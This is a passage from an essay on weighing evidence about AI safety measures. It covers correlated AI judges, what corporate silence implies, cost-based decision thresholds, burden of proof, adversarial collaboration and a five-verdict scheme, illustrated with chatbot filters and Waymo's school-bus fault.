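If both teams would always get the same result, the second report adds no evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the related point that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more it differs from the first. A team deciding what to examine next would therefore learn more from victims' records or a different set of prompts than from another run of the same benchmark.

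Assessors who use AI models as graders can easily overestimate how much independent evidence they have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into the equivalent number of independent judges:

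k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5. Choosing models from different families did not remove the shared errors, so an assessor needs to check some of the grades against people's judgements instead of adding another model.

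### What silence means

Sometimes missing information is informative, as when a deployer announces that a filter works but will not publish the failure rate, or when an outside assessment ends without a report.

Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) independently developed an economic argument for treating such silence as bad news. Suppose five companies have filters that stop 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of harmful requests, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If none of them publishes, customers expect the average, 50%, so the companies at 70% and 90% gain by publishing. Customers then expect 30% from the three silent companies, so the company at 50% gains by publishing too. That lowers the expected figure to 20%, which gives the company at 30% a reason to publish. Only the worst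 company has nothing to gain, so customers can infer its result from its silence.

Inferring a poor result from a company's silence depends on conditions that often fail. Hotz and Xiao point out that companies need a verifiable and nearly costless way to disclose quality. A detailed report on a filter can help attackers or competitors, and a company that fears lawsuits may withhold good results along with bad ones. The company also has to know its own result. If it never measured the failure rate, its silence is not evidence of a high one, but it also has little evidence for its claim that the filter works.

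Readers must also draw the right conclusion when a company withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of non-disclosure unless they got repeated feedback. A company can therefore benefit from silence even when the theory predicts that it should not.

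A company's silence about its results is also evidence of whether a safety measure worked. If a company would withhold its filter's failure rate 30% of the time when the filter worked and 90% of the time when it failed, the likelihood ratio is 0.33, and silence lowers the probability that the filter worked from 50% to 25%. If security concerns would make the company withhold the rate 80% of the time even when the filter worked, the ratio is 0.89 and the probability falls only to 47%. A reader therefore has to judge whether the stated reason for secrecy would apply equally to good news. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence arguably would apply equally. It is harder to find such a reason for X's failure to give the Canadian regulator the total behind its claim that Grok's violations had halved.

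The same reasoning applies to a campaign group that announces a test of a chatbot and never publishes it.

Readers can't interpret a lack of published findings unless they know that an assessment took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract clause under which a developer may block publication of the findings but must still allow disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. This is much weaker than a right to publish, but it at least prevents the developer from keeping an unwelcome assessment secret.

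### The same probability can justify different decisions

A reader who thinks a measure has a 52% chance of having worked still has to decide whether to rely on it. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If T is the cost of trusting a measure that failed, R is the cost of rejecting one that worked, and p is the probability that it worked, then trusting it has the lower expected cost when

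p > T / (T + R)

Two examples are a filter on a chatbot that will stay online with or without it, and a software fix for driverless cars that have been passing stopped school buses. Rejecting the filter means switching it off, while rejecting the fix means suspending the cars. The losses are invented, and the smaller loss in each example is set to 1.

| | Chatbot filter | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
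| Cost of wrongly trusting (T) | 1 (some harmless questions refused for no benefit) | 20 (children at risk) |
| Cost of wrongly rejecting (R) | 10 (harmful answers that the filter would have stopped) | 1 (lost journeys and income) |
| Probability needed to trust it | 9% | 95% |
| Expected cost of trusting it at 52% | 0.48 | 9.6 |
| Expected cost of rejecting it at 52% | 5.2 | 0.52 |

The same evidence justifies keeping the filter and suspending the cars, and neither decision would change at 21%. The threshold for keeping the filter is low only because the chatbot stays online with or without it. If the company wanted to open the chatbot to young children because it now had a filter, a mistake would do much more harm and the company would need far better evidence.

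Waymo and Austin's school district disagreed about this kind of decision as well as about the software. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. It could also have argued that a halt would put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who pass school buses too. But the district asked for a halt only at certain places and times, so an unnecessary halt would have done fairly little harm. Waymo needed to be very confident in the fix to justify refusing, and its public evidence did not support that much confidence.

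Partly restricting a deployment is often better than halting it or letting it continue unrestricted, especially while someone runs a better test. Waymo used this approach for two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA notices, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for cars that could enter closed construction zones, and tightened its weather limits because cars could drive into standing water.

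### Who should bear the burden of proof

If the evidence remains inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses the argument. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of advanced AI should have to show that their risks are below an acceptable level, as manufacturers in other high-risk industries do. Even makers of infant cribs often have to provide evidence that their products are safe.

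The deployer is usually best able to produce the evidence, since it holds the logs and can switch the measure off for a comparison. It also profits from the product, while other people may suffer the harm. If it got the benefit of every doubt, it would have a reason not to measure anything.

Critics of a strict burden of proof reply that nobody yet knows what would prove an advanced AI system safe, so a literal requirement could amount to a ban. It could also hold back careful companies while careless ones continued elsewhere. Applied to safety measures in particular, it would leave users without a cheap filter while the company tried to prove that it worked. Outsiders could also use weak reports to force a company into one expensive study after another.

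These objections are strong against a demand for proof but much weaker against a demand for evidence in proportion to the risk. A reasonable rule is that whoever wants to expose others to a risk must show that the probability of success is above the threshold. Waymo would have to justify continuing to operate near schools, and a critic who wanted to switch off the chatbot filter would have to show that it was almost certainly useless. Outsiders should also bear the burden of proof for their own accusations. A critic can point to a gap in the evidence to argue that the company has not shown that its filter works, but needs evidence of what the company knew to claim that it knew the filter didn't work.

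### Agreeing on a deciding test

The disputing parties can also design a test together instead of exchanging reports. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) calls this adversarial collaboration. The parties agree on a test that should settle the question and on what each result would mean, then run it with an arbiter's help.

To settle the disagreement, a test needs a likelihood ratio far from 1 whether the fix passes or fails. Suppose a deployer and a charity agree that a chatbot would give harmful answers to about 10% of prompts if a fix worked and 25% if it failed. They write 200 new prompts, half each, and agree that 35 or fewer harmful answers will count as a pass. A working fix would almost always pass, and a failed one would pass by chance less than 1% of the time. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of more than 100, enough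 to raise the 21% in the worked example to at least 96%. In practice, grading mistakes would limit the ratio. If there were even a 5% chance that lenient grading would let a failed fix pass, the ratio would be below 20.

Psychologists completed an adversarial collaboration about accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether news is true before they share it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their group's own experiments and found that the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group. A rival team had reviewed earlier work and written that the prompts had "little to no effect" among Republicans.

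The two teams then analysed the same data together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* covers 21 studies with 27,828 participants, analysed in 70 ways. In all 70 analyses, the prompts made Republicans better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones. Fleischman (2024) reports in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* that the prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3–14.6% among Republicans and 7.6–19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis.

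This settled whether the prompts had any effect on Republicans, but the teams disagreed about whether the effect was smaller than for Democrats. The difference between the parties was statistically significant in half of the 70 analyses. The teams had considered different analyses critical, so each could find some support for its original view. They would have had a better chance of resolving this if they had chosen one main analysis beforehand. The studies also asked people what they would share, so even full agreement would not have established what the prompts do on a real social network.

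People rarely concede defeat in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, but none said that the results favoured their opponent more. Most rated the work as better than their other projects, and 27 would do it again. These answers are probably too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration responded. Participants recommended having a trusted arbiter and signing a written agreement before the data came in.

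Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean does not guarantee that both sides will accept it. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls an opponent who would accept beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, then find a plausible way to reconcile the two within minutes of seeing it. The agreement is still useful to everyone else, because a regulator or journalist can compare the new explanation with what the opponent had accepted.

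No AI company and outside critic seem to have designed and completed a test of a safety measure together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes what may be the nearest arrangement, a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models. This gave each company an outside view of its models, but the two did not design a test together. An adversarial collaboration of that kind would be too slow for a fault that endangers people now, so the deployer may have to restrict the product until the result is available.

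### Five possible verdicts

"It worked" and "it failed" are too few options for most disputes. The table lists five verdicts and the minimum evidence for each. Its example results are invented and concern a filter that the deployer said would at least halve harmful answers. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | A test whose methods and publication the deployer does not control, on the product users get, with a fair comparison; the whole interval meets the promised size for everyone the claim covers | Harmful answers fell by 55–73% |
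| Worked within a narrower scope | The same quality of evidence for a clearly named group, product or type of attack, but not for the rest of the claim | They fell by 55–73% in the app, but nobody has tested the website |
| Not shown | No adequate test, or results compatible with both success and failure | Anything from a 5% rise to a 60% fall |
| Failed | An adequate test on the right version, after the measure reached users; the whole interval falls short of the promised size | They fell by 15–43% |
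| Made things worse | A comparison with no measure in place; the whole interval shows an increase in harm, and other causes are unlikely | They rose by 8–44% |

If the deployer claimed that the measure reduced actual harm, a verdict that it worked needs evidence about that harm, not only tests of the system's answers. Measures against deliberate misuse also need testing by people who adapt their methods to get around them, and the results should state how much effort those testers made.

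An assessor should start from "not shown", and a deployer's own figures will rarely be enough to change that verdict. "Not shown" is also the right verdict for the worked example, since a 21% chance that the measure worked makes failure likely but does not establish it. An assessor should not use "not shown" to avoid an unwelcome conclusion when an adequate test exists.

A measure that failed may still be worth keeping. The filter in the "failed" row was judged a failure because the deployer had promised to halve harmful answers, but it still reduced them by at least 15%, so switching it off would probably hurt users. "Made things worse" is a much more serious finding and needs more evidence than one bad month after the launch. An assessor has to rule out growth in use and better reporting as causes of a rise in reported harm, and should also check whether harm has moved to other products.

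Each verdict applies to one claim, so a single measure can receive several verdicts. Waymo's assurance that its updates would resolve the school-bus problem failed, because its cars kept passing stopped buses after every affected vehicle had the fix. Its later claim of "material improvement" was not shown, because nobody outside the company knew how many stopped buses its cars had encountered.
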